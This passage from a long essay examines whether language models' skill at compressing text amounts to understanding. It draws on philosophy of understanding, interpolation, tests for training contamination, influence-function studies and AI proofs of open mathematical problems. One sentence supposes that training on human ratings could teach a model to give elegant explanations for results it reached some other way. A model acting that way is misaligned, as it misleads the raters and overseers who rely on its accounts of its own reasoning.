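| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

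(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures for images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

If the size of its weights is not counted, Chinchilla beat every standard compressor, even on images and speech, although its training data was mainly text. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to learn patterns from its input. It processed only 2,048 bytes at a time, and compression improved further into each piece. The small transformer they had trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

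Counting the model's weights as part of the compressed output changes the ranking. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so its output for one gigabyte of text is about 140 times the size of the original. The small transformer does best, at 17.7% of the original size. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would overtake LZMA2 only on collections of more than about 950 gigabytes of text. Modern language models are trained on far more text than that, so counting the weights doesn't undermine the claim that they compress their training text.

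### Later measurements

Much smaller models now come close to Chinchilla's results on text. The program in *Nacrith* (2026) compresses 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 0.94 bits per byte, or about 12% of the original size. Its model is roughly 60 times smaller than the 8-billion-weight model in a rival program. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026), Adams, Neubauer and colleagues used a model with half a billion weights to compress a similar amount of Wikipedia text to about a seventh of its size. At 16 bits per weight, both models are still larger than the uncompressed text.

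Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress better are also more capable by comparing 31 models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured compression on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

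In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the programming part with newer models and found no clear relation between compression and score. After they added more programming languages and kinds of task, and briefly trained each model to answer in the expected format, they found a strong but curved relation. Each equal reduction in bits per character multiplied the score by about the same factor, so the same improvement in compression raised the score more among the better models. Individual benchmarks fitted the curve less well than the combined score did.

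These correlations are evidence that compression is relevant to ability. But models with more weights and more training usually improve on both measures, so the correlations can't show that a model uses the same regularities to compress text and to solve the benchmark problems.

Some studies instead use "compression" to mean how much detail about the input a model discards internally. This is measured from the model's internal states, whereas the loss depends only on its outputs. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that models closer to the theoretical optimum for this kind of compression do better on six benchmarks.

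### What a low loss establishes

Almost no strings are compressible, so a model that shrinks unfamiliar text to a tenth of its size must be using regularities in that text. The text has to be unfamiliar because a model can also compress passages it has memorized. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorization may account for some of its success in compressing Wikipedia text.

The size of the loss is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Finzi and colleagues point out that there is little or nothing to learn from either highly repetitive code, which is easy to predict, or randomly generated passwords, which are impossible to predict.

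We also can't tell from the loss which regularities a model has found, because the loss combines the bits saved by all of them. Suppose a text contains one sum with a three-digit answer in every 10,000 tokens. A model that can't add needs about 10 bits for the answer, while all 10,000 tokens take about 33,000 bits at 3.3 bits per token. Learning to add perfectly would reduce the loss by 0.03%, and predicting commas slightly better could easily reduce it more.

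Good compression also doesn't show how a model represents the regularities it has found. An answer takes the same number of bits to encode whether the model stored it or calculated it, as long as the model gives it the same probability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this limit explicit for prequential coding, which it describes as measuring predictive information rather than information at the level of meaning or representation.

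## Whether understanding is a kind of compression

A model's loss shows how far it can compress a text, but not which regularities it uses. This gap would matter much less if understanding were compression, because any model that compressed text well would then understand it. Queloz and Beckmann observe that many researchers in information theory and AI hold some version of this view, but philosophers who write about understanding seldom mention compression.

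Philosophers came close to this idea in the 1970s. Carl Hempel, a leading philosopher of scientific explanation, had distrusted appeals to understanding because a bad explanation can also make people feel that they understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge has a psychological side too, yet few people conclude that it is merely subjective. Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed unificationism, the view that we understand more when we can derive more phenomena from fewer basic assumptions or patterns of argument. Newton's laws are a standard example because the same few equations cover falling stones, tides, moons and comets.

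### The identity view

In *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin starts from Leibniz's observation in 1686 that some equation describes a curve through any finite set of points scattered on a page. The existence of an equation therefore doesn't show that the points follow a law, but if they are random, the equation will be extremely complicated. Chaitin makes this precise by treating a theory as a computer program that prints the facts. A program can always do this by containing the facts word for word, but it is then as long as the facts and explains nothing. A theory succeeds only to the extent that it is shorter than what it explains. Chaitin summarizes this as "comprehension is compression" and treats the degree of compression as a measure of how well someone understands.

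Queloz and Beckmann find similar ideas in the work of the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. In Schmidhuber's version, nobody needs to store separately what they can already predict. They cite Hutter, among others, for the idea that good enough compression turns into understanding.

As with Kolmogorov complexity, we can rarely be sure that we have found the minimum. Chaitin proved that we need a theory of about N bits to show that an N-bit program is the shortest one for its output.

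### Sutskever's detective story

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, applied the idea to language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality." He reasoned that the statistics of text come from people with thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things, and that nobody can compress those statistics well without understanding what produces them. At an event that year, described in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he said that the network learns a representation of the process that produced the text.

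Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel in which the model has to predict the culprit's name when the detective announces it on the last page. Queloz and Beckmann, who retell the example, point out that guessing the butler is not enough, because the answer depends on the book's particular combination of facts, lies and motives.

The story is a good argument that *perfect* prediction would require something like solving the crime, at least if the model hasn't already read the book or a review of it, but a much weaker argument that *good* prediction would. With ten equally likely suspects, a model that has no idea who did it needs 3.3 bits to encode the name. A novel takes about 378,000 bits at the rate used earlier, so getting the name right improves compression by less than one part in 100,000. A model that followed the plot would save bits elsewhere too, for instance when a guilty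 character avoids a question. But a model could also save many bits by getting better at spelling, grammar and stock phrases.

In a talk later in 2023, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever gave a more formal reason why learning to predict text should help with other tasks. He imagined compressing two files together. A good compressor will use patterns in one file to shorten the other. If the files take up 100 megabytes each when compressed separately but only 150 in total when compressed together, they share 50 megabytes of structure. If one file is a huge collection of text and the other is a task such as translation, then the better the compressor, the more the text helps with the task. This plausibly explains why training on text is so widely useful, but the shared structure may lie in the files' wording rather than in the world they describe.

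Sutskever later pointed out that models perform unevenly. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that a fifteen-year-old, with a tiny fraction of a model's training data, knows less but knows it more deeply. In one of his examples, a model fixed a bug by introducing a second one, then fixed the second by bringing back the first. Models have become much better programmers since then, but his remarks are still hard to reconcile with the claim that predicting text well already amounts to understanding.

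### Wilkenfeld's conditions

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, gives the idea a more careful form. Just before an exam, students may have memorized a logical proof of 20 or 30 steps that their teacher couldn't recite. The teacher remembers some basic facts and rules and can rebuild the proof from them. For Wilkenfeld, this ability to generate the details from a small core is what understanding consists in. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that

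- they have a mental representation of it and a process for drawing information from that representation;
- the two together yield more information of a kind that is useful in the context, including information about what is relevant;
- the representation is accurate; and
- it has a shorter description length.

The usefulness condition excludes trivia, such as which fonts a logic textbook uses. The account is comparative, so it also allows for very slight understanding. When Wilkenfeld says he is late because a meeting ran long, his six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can infer much more from the same explanation, and so understands his lateness better.

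Suppose 22 measurements follow a simple curve with some random error. A complicated curve that bends to fit the errors may describe those 22 points more briefly than the simple curve plus a list of errors. Wilkenfeld accepts the awkward consequence that the complicated curve then gives us more understanding, if we want to understand only those measurements. The simple curve is better only if we also care about measurements that nobody has made yet.

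### Understanding as a model of relations

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish understanding from compression, which they regard as only its "shadow". On their account, to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts are related, which helps one predict data about the domain and makes it possible to compress that data. A novice driver may know only to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid keeps the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can stop the fluid from circulating. The mechanic can therefore predict which repair will help.

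Queloz and Beckmann's account is closer to Wilkenfeld's than this suggests. Both require something in the head that generates information about the subject, and Queloz and Beckmann even count a more compressed model as deeper understanding. The accounts differ on what makes it understanding at all. Wilkenfeld thinks it is the amount of useful information that comes out of a short description, while Queloz and Beckmann think it is the match between the relations in the model and those in the domain.

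A thought experiment by the philosopher Georgi Gardiner, which Morales Carbonell recounts in *Compressing Graphs*, gives the second answer some support. Two robots have the same information about a topic, but one stores it as a plain list of statements and the other adds something like hyperlinks between them. Gardiner considers the second robot's state more valuable. If the second robot also understands more, that is a problem for the identity view, because its links take up space. It compresses the information less than the first robot does, unless the links let it drop some of the statements.

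### The zip file and the stenographer

A program that makes zip files seems to compress text without understanding it. It looks for repeated strings and gives common symbols shorter codes. Taken literally, Chaitin's slogan implies that the program understands every file a little. Queloz and Beckmann grant that it is sensitive to some structure, since researchers have turned such compressors into crude predictors of text. But the program finds patterns only in the strings of symbols, not in what the text is about.

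Their stenographer, who abbreviates Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, is a harder case. Suppose each entry takes 200 bits, 170 for words and notation and 30 for the planet's position. Shorthand shortens the words. Kepler's laws predict the position from the date and a few numbers describing the orbits, so only the small error in the prediction has to be written down. The table uses invented figures and ignores the space for the shorthand key and the laws, which the records need only once.

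| How each entry is stored | Words and notation | Position | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| In shorthand | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| In full, using Kepler's laws | 170 | 4 | 174 |
| In shorthand, using Kepler's laws | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Understanding the planets takes more than shortening the records about them. Shorthand saves 160 bits per entry and Kepler's laws save only 26, but Kepler's laws help predict where Venus will be tomorrow and shorthand does not.

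The stenographer's method is shallow compression, which exploits regularities in how data are written rather than in what they describe. Shorthand would work just as well if the dates in the records were shuffled, but Kepler's laws would then save almost no space. Translating the records into another language would force the stenographer to invent new abbreviations, while the laws would still hold.

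Even compression that isn't shallow can vary in depth. Kepler described how the planets move, and Newton explained why they move that way. For the positions of Venus alone, Newton's laws might save hardly any more bits than Kepler's. They save more over a wider range of data, so Queloz and Beckmann grade understanding by its breadth as well as by its accuracy and brevity.

The stenographer is a problem for Wilkenfeld too. Someone who memorized the shorthand version could recite every position Brahe recorded, from a shorter description than Brahe's, and would therefore seem to understand the planets better than Brahe did. Wilkenfeld agrees that not every compression should count as understanding. He replies that people can hardly ever store a proof as a mere pattern of symbols, although a computer can do so perfectly well. This may be enough for the account of human understanding he wants,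 but it doesn't help with language models, which are very good at storing patterns of symbols.

A defender of the identity view can answer that the stenographer stopped too early. Getting from 40 bits to 14 requires Kepler's laws or something equivalent, so the best possible compressor would have to find them. This part of Sutskever's argument is correct. But nobody knows how close a given language model is to the best possible compression, and until it reaches that point, it can improve by finding regularities of either kind.

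### The Sheffer stroke

Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "not", "and", "or" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one connective, A ↑ B, is enough. It means "not both A and B". "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Four years later Jean Nicod reduced the axioms of this logic to a single formula.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this example against unificationism in 1993. No system could have fewer connectives, yet this one makes reasoning harder. For instance, Queloz and Beckmann's formula for "A if and only if B" contains 12 letters and 11 strokes. (A more economical one has six letters.)

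Wilkenfeld replies that most of us could only learn the stroke system by rote, so it compresses nothing for us. He knew a graduate student who had memorized an entire proof about such a system for an exam, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. Queloz and Beckmann appeal instead to the two-part code, which counts the length of the encoded data as well as the length of the model. The stroke shortens the list of basic terms but lengthens almost everything we write with them, so in everyday reasoning it makes the total longer. For someone studying logic itself, though, it is a real discovery that one connective can define all the others.

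Their reply is the better one, but counting bits doesn't measure how long a description takes to produce a result. Nicod's axiom, the rules for using it and the instruction to try every possible derivation make up a very short description of all the theorems of this logic. Someone who had only that description might wait indefinitely for a useful theorem. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) follows Chaitin but adds a condition on speed, describing science as running models that reach a result sooner than the events themselves do. Queloz and Beckmann get a similar effect by requiring that people be able to work with a model in their heads.

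### Practical wisdom

Some philosophers think the deepest understanding resists compression. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom sees what to do in a particular case without applying a rule, and an experienced judge or craftsman may be unable to state any rules. Such people are a problem for Chaitin's further claim that we understand something only if we can program it.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model need not consist of statements. A chess grandmaster's sense of a position is a model too, even if the grandmaster can't put it into words. Wise people don't store every detail of every dilemma they have faced, yet their judgement carries over to new ones. Queloz and Beckmann take this as evidence that wise people have compressed their experience. The reply is fair, because something can be hard to put into words without being long. But it infers compression from success in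 new cases, as people also do with language models, so practical wisdom can't independently support that inference.

### The text or the world

A language model trained only on text is in much the same position as the stenographer. The model can shorten the records by learning about the planets or by learning how people write about them. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression alone does not establish *what* a system understands.

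The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A map of Manhattan is normally a vehicle for understanding how the streets are laid out, but if a designer studies its colours and fonts, the map itself is the object. Likewise, text could be a language model's vehicle for understanding the world, or it could be all that the model understands.

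Some structure in text is also much deeper than the rest. A system that has learned English grammar has found something far more valuable than one that only counts which words follow which, though grammar is still about language. Whether compression counts as shallow therefore depends on the subject. Using grammar to shorten Brahe's records is shallow if the subject is astronomy, but not if it is English.

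Finding states inside a model that correlate with planets or bridges may not show that the model represents them. Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that we should expect such states anyway, because efficient compression requires internal states that correlate with whatever produced the text. On this view, only the states that the model uses would count as representations.

Queloz and Beckmann list the signs by which we recognise understanding in people: concise explanations, accurate predictions, success on hard new cases, sensible answers to "what if" questions, and mistakes that follow a pattern. They say these signs work because people can rarely show them consistently without a suitable mental model. Nobody has established that the same is true of language models. A model trained on thousands of textbooks could state Kepler's laws perfectly without using them to predict anything.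 Better evidence of understanding would be working out that an imaginary planet 7.3 times as far from the Sun as Earth would take 19.7 years to orbit it, since that answer is unlikely to be in the training data.

### Opaque understanding

Kepler's laws fit on a postcard. Queloz and Beckmann think that human understanding takes such a compact form largely for social reasons. We depend on experts and need quick ways to tell whom to trust, so experts have to be able to display what they understand. They also have to teach it, and only so much fits into a course of lectures. Limited memory favours simple models as well, but on its own it would allow much messier ones. The resulting aim is to find the model M that minimizes

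L(D_future|M) + λL(M).

This is the minimum description length principle applied to future data, except for the number λ, which sets how much the model's length matters compared with its accuracy. Since nobody has future data, people use past data.

Training that rewards only accuracy does little to keep the second term small. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect it to produce what they call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to explain. They count many of today's neural networks and large climate models as examples.

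If they are right, researchers who examine a language model's internals shouldn't expect to find a few short laws. Failing to find them wouldn't show that the model relied on a table or on shallow compression, because it might represent the relations in a subject through thousands of overlapping parts that no one can read. Good performance can therefore be evidence of internal structure without being evidence that people can follow that structure.

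However, training rewards more than accuracy. Weight decay may favour simpler solutions, though the network keeps the same number of weights whatever it learns. Later training on human ratings can reward clear explanations. But the raters see only the model's answers, so a model could learn to give an elegant explanation for a result it reached in some other way.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of organization to look for in a network: internal states that represent a single thing or property, connections between such states that hold particular facts, and compact circuits that replace many memorized facts with one principle. Such a circuit might be simple enough for people to understand even if nobody could describe the whole network.

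## Whether the inputs on which models are tested are new

The third premise of the argument from finite weights is that the inputs on which models succeed are new to them, so the argument depends on test questions like the one about an imaginary planet's orbit. But an input that is new in one respect can be thoroughly familiar in another.

### Senses of "new"

Almost any long sentence is new as a string of words. Even 33 trillion tokens of training text contain at most 33 trillion different passages of 20 tokens, a tiny fraction of Miller's 10^30 sentences of 20 words. Models therefore meet unseen strings all the time, and a right answer to one of them shows little if only the wording is new. Other kinds of novelty are more demanding:

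| What is new | Example | What could still give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | "Would you kindly tell me what 12 and 30 make?" | A table of small sums |
| The contents of a familiar template | 4,738,216 + 1,950,377 | A rule that looks back two columns for carries |
| The combination of known parts | A sum in Roman numerals, to be answered in French | Separate rules for numerals, sums and French number words |
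| The range | A sum of 100-digit numbers, after training on shorter ones | The two-column rule, about 64% of the time |
| The problem itself, for everyone | A proof of an open conjecture | Known techniques in a new arrangement |

These kinds of novelty don't form a single scale of difficulty. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) discusses questions that language models get wrong even though they contain nothing unfamiliar. A model that learned "Plato taught Aristotle" in training can say whom Plato taught, but may fail when asked who taught Aristotle. It reverses the relation easily if the sentence is in its input. The paper compares this with 1929 experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to the food when they were hungry later. They had learned something that was of no use to them at the time,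 which language models often fail to do. In the Plato example, only the use of the fact is new. By Evans's standard, the weights seem to lack a single state that is used to answer both questions.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the usual geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation doesn't support a claim sceptics often make about neural networks. The claim is that networks only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between their training examples, and that they fail when they have to extrapolate beyond them.

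The definition treats each input as a list of d numbers, which is a point in a space of d dimensions. The convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N is the set of all their mixtures

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N,

where none of the numbers a₁, …, a_N is negative and together they add up to 1. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. In two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A model interpolates on a new point that lies in the hull, and extrapolates on any other.

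Suppose a form has 20 yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are 1,048,576 ways to fill it in, and a model trains on all of them except the form with 20 yeses. Each training form adds up to at most 19, so every weighted average of training forms does too. The missing form adds up to 20, so it lies outside the hull. The same reasoning works for any other omitted form if we swap the coding of yes and no on the questions marked no. The model has to extrapolate even though it trained on more than 99.9999% of possible inputs.

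Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem from 1988 about points spread evenly through a ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless N exceeds

2^(d/2) / d.

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points, and for a picture of 784 pixels it is about 10^115. These numbers are rough because the theorem concerns the limit of large d. They are so large because most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its boundary, a reason that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives. In 100 dimensions, the outer 5% of a ball's radius contains 99.4% of its volume, so a new point will probably be near the edge, with few training points beyond it.

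Results for real pictures are similar. Balestriero and colleagues ran CIFAR photographs through a trained image classifier that describes each one with 512 numbers, and picked some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 92% of the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. That share fell to 21% with 20 numbers and to zero with 30. They conclude that successful models extrapolate almost all the time, so extrapolation in this sense can't be what makes models fail.

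A table can also extrapolate in this sense, so extrapolation doesn't show that such models have found general rules. Suppose the task is to decide whether a form has more than ten yeses. For a missing form, a crude table copies the answer from a random stored form that differs on one question. It would be right about 82% of the time, while extrapolating every time. Interpolation can also be hard. The number 7,919 lies between 7,918 and 7,920, but knowing whether those two are prime doesn't help decide whether 7,919 is.

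The classification also depends on the choice of coordinates. If two training points lie on a quarter circle at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a test point halfway along the arc has an angle of 45°, which is between their angles of 0° and 90°, so a model interpolates. But if the points are described by their two coordinates instead, the test point at (0.71, 0.71) lies off the straight line between the training points, so a model extrapolates. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) uses a similar illustration with two neurons to reply to Balestriero and colleagues. In small image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 activations, the layer could be reconstructed from eight or even four numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. Most test pictures fell inside the hull in those few coordinates, but a picture's closeness to training pictures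 still predicted the classifier's accuracy better than whether the picture lay inside the hull.

Closeness is therefore the more useful notion, but it has to be measured in coordinates that the network has learned, and those are part of its internal structure. This also makes "only interpolates" a much weaker criticism. Millière and Buckner mention the idea that models may generalize so flexibly because they mix vectors in their learned space. If the coordinates of that space track the subject matter, a mixture of two familiar cases can be a sensible answer to a third.

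### How researchers check for novelty

The simplest check is to search the training text for the test question, for example by looking for any run of 13 words that occurs in both. This requires access to the training text, which the developers of the strongest models don't publish. The search also finds only matching words, so finding no match is weak evidence that a question is new. "Anna had 12 apples and gave 5 to Ben" shares no long run of words with "after Ben took 5 of her dozen apples, Anna counted the rest". Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite a 2023 finding that such searches can miss rephrased test questions that still affect a model's score. They also found answers to English questions in Spanish and Portuguese documents.

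Another check is to alter the questions, for instance by changing the names and numbers, and compare the scores. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a fraction m of the original problems and solves any other problem with probability s. Then

score on the originals = m + (1 − m)s, and score on the altered versions = s.

If a model gets 90% on the originals and 80% on the altered versions, m is 0.10 / 0.20, which would mean that the model had memorized half of the test. Even a drop from 90% to 88% would mean that it had memorized a sixth. This is only a rough estimate, because the calculation assumes that both versions are equally hard and that the model remembers easy and difficult problems equally often. The 80% is still good evidence against a table of answers, however much of the original test the model had memorized. It is weaker evidence against a collection of templates, because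 the altered problems still have a familiar form. Adding an irrelevant fact, or giving the result and asking for one of the starting numbers, makes a stricter test.

Researchers can also change the rules of a task. In base ten, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine, 7 + 5 makes one nine with 3 left over, so the answer is 63. Someone who understands carrying can adapt, while a system that has stored base-ten sums will tend to answer 62. A wrong answer is ambiguous, since the system might have a good carrying procedure that works only in base ten. Ruis and colleagues mention several studies from 2022 to 2024 in which models' reasoning depended on how often similar problems occurred in the training data. Either a collection of narrow rules or a general procedure that the model applies less reliably in unfamiliar contexts would produce this pattern.

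### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis and colleagues looked for the training documents that influenced a model's answers. The ideal experiment would remove one document, retrain the model and measure how the probability of its answer changed. Repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate the change using the existing weights. They applied these to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and 5 million passages of 512 tokens from the models' training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematics problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

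The answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical problems, the researchers found only two answers among the top passages for the smaller model and none for the larger. Absence from the sample doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems they found intermediate results elsewhere in the sample, in passages that had little influence.

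Influential passages for the mathematical problems often showed how to solve them. For all 20 slope problems with the larger model, and 16 with the smaller, the 100 most influential passages included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A passage that helped with one slope problem tended to help with the others, which rarely happened between factual questions. Ruis and colleagues describe the models as drawing on procedural knowledge for the mathematical problems.

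The sample covered only part of the training text, so the search might have missed a few rare documents with the worked answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums, partly because the influential passages they found were so relevant. They also found that some of the correlation between problems came from how the steps were laid out, though most of it seemed to come from the procedure. The result is good evidence that these models didn't retrieve their answers to the mathematical problems. It also fits the claim that the models reuse parts across cases, because the same passages contributed to many answers. But the study traced where the ability came from, which doesn't establish whether the model now uses a general formula or a set of narrower rules learned from the same pages.

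### Problems that nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data, but it can be hard to establish that nobody has solved it. In late 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the news site AIChief, the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. The problems were considered open only because the people keeping track of them had missed those papers.

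Later results don't have this weakness. In February 2026, experts set a group of research problems called First Proof, at least a couple of which had been open for years before those experts solved them. After feedback from specialists, OpenAI judged that at least five of its model's proofs were probably correct. In May, another OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how to arrange points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid. According to The Decoder, the model's arrangement gives about 1% more pairs than the grid for each doubling of the number of points, and the model used tools from algebraic number theory rather than geometry. The result therefore combines known parts in a new way. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and had no special machinery for searching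 through proof strategies.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a result. It classes 63% of the 372 as full solutions. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a system might sometimes find by trying many cases, and most of the rest were general proofs.

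Two further proofs followed later that month. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, limits how strongly waves can focus at a typical time, although they may focus very strongly for a moment. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October, using a new auxiliary differential equation.

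The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. An input is a list of conditions on n variables, each of which can be true or false. A condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value, and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together. Trying every possibility takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm replaces cn with a quantity proportional to

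n × (log log n) / √(log n).

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c is small enough and the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's model also refuted ETH. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI's model found its own refutation on the same day, according to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026).

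Neither model could have retrieved its refutation, since most experts believed the opposite. OpenAI's model also could not have discovered the faster algorithm by timing programs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, which is far more than any computer could hold. It is faster only on larger inputs, so the model could only have found it by mathematical argument.

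### What the proofs show about mechanism

These proofs show that models do not only look up answers, even in the looser sense of returning the answer to the most similar stored question. They are less informative about what the models do instead, because known techniques, extensive search and automatic checking could have contributed, as could a deep grasp of the subject.

Known techniques clearly mattered. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, and Fortnow notes that two computer scientists soon posted simpler proofs. Two companies' models refuted ETH on the same day, which also suggests that the necessary pieces were already in the literature. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can keep people away from a problem, and he expects models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. A problem's age is therefore a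 poor measure of how far its solution is from existing knowledge. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof shows that models can contribute new objects as well as new arrangements of old ones.

A system that combines known techniques is still very different from a table. It must apply the same technique in places where nobody has applied it before, which is clearly reuse. It must also choose techniques well. Suppose that a proof takes ten steps and that each step could use any of 1,000 known techniques. That gives 10^30 sequences. If writing out one attempt takes 20,000 tokens, 14 million tokens allow about 700 attempts. Even 4,000 problems at 20 million tokens each, the upper end of Leech and colleagues' estimate for the October results, would allow only 4 million attempts. The numbers of steps and techniques are invented, but no plausible choice would make blind search feasible.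 The models must therefore exploit regularities in which techniques suit which problems.

Search can still make a model look more reliable than it is. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and a checker rejects every faulty proof, 5,000 attempts will produce a correct proof more than 99% of the time. That is the success rate of the whole system, while the model alone is wrong 999 times in 1,000. OpenAI has sometimes used a lot of search. Scientific American describes a prompt that told a model to divide its work among up to 64 parallel agents. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all of the 372 results came from one agent and one prompt. For local smoothing and ETH, OpenAI's models first produced proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and versions for the proof checker Lean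 followed a day later, so Lean probably confirmed those proofs but did little to find them.

A model's written work also complicates the inference to internal structure. A model that produces 14 million tokens can record partial results, return to them and correct them. Some of the organization that makes a proof possible may therefore be in this text, much as a person's long multiplication is partly on the paper. The weights still have to produce each step and determine what to try next.

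Mathematics is also unusual because correct reasoning in it can be checked by form alone. Lean accepts a proof if each step follows the rules, whatever the symbols refer to. Shallow compression, like the stenographer's, therefore differs much less from Kepler's kind in mathematics than in astronomy. A model that proves theorems has to respect the logical relations between statements, and it is hard to see how it could do so in proofs this long without internal states that track those relations. But we can't infer from this that its states track planets when it writes about planets.

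Experts can read the proofs to judge how original the ideas are, but this is slow. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) discusses an AI proof on a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. He found interesting ideas buried in it, and the Lean version gave him no understanding.

Fortnow expects that recombining known ideas will not be enough to settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the question needs new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own", and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody has a good approach to it. His earlier expectations are a reason for caution, because in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling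 in the details of his proofs, and he admits he failed to imagine it finding the proofs itself within five years.

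## Failures on longer inputs and what they show

Models that can prove open conjectures may still make mistakes on routine tasks when the input is long enough. Length generalization is the ability to perform correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. Many researchers treat it as a test of whether a model has learned a general procedure, because a procedure such as column addition works for any number of columns.

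A standard test is parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 1101 the answer is yes. A two-state automaton can solve parity at any length, but changing any one symbol changes the answer, so a rule that ignores even one position does no better than guessing on random strings. Approximate rules work much better for addition, where looking back only two columns for carries gets most short sums right.

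In early experiments, making models larger often didn't help them handle longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2021 Nogueira and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 3 billion weights to add 15-digit numbers, and none could add 20-digit numbers. After training on 30 digits, however, models could generalize to 60. In 2022 Anil and colleagues also found that model size and the amount of training data were often not what mattered. Several groups, including Kazemnejad and colleagues in 2023, saw accuracy fall as problems needed more reasoning steps. Zhou and colleagues then conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer.

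### C-RASP

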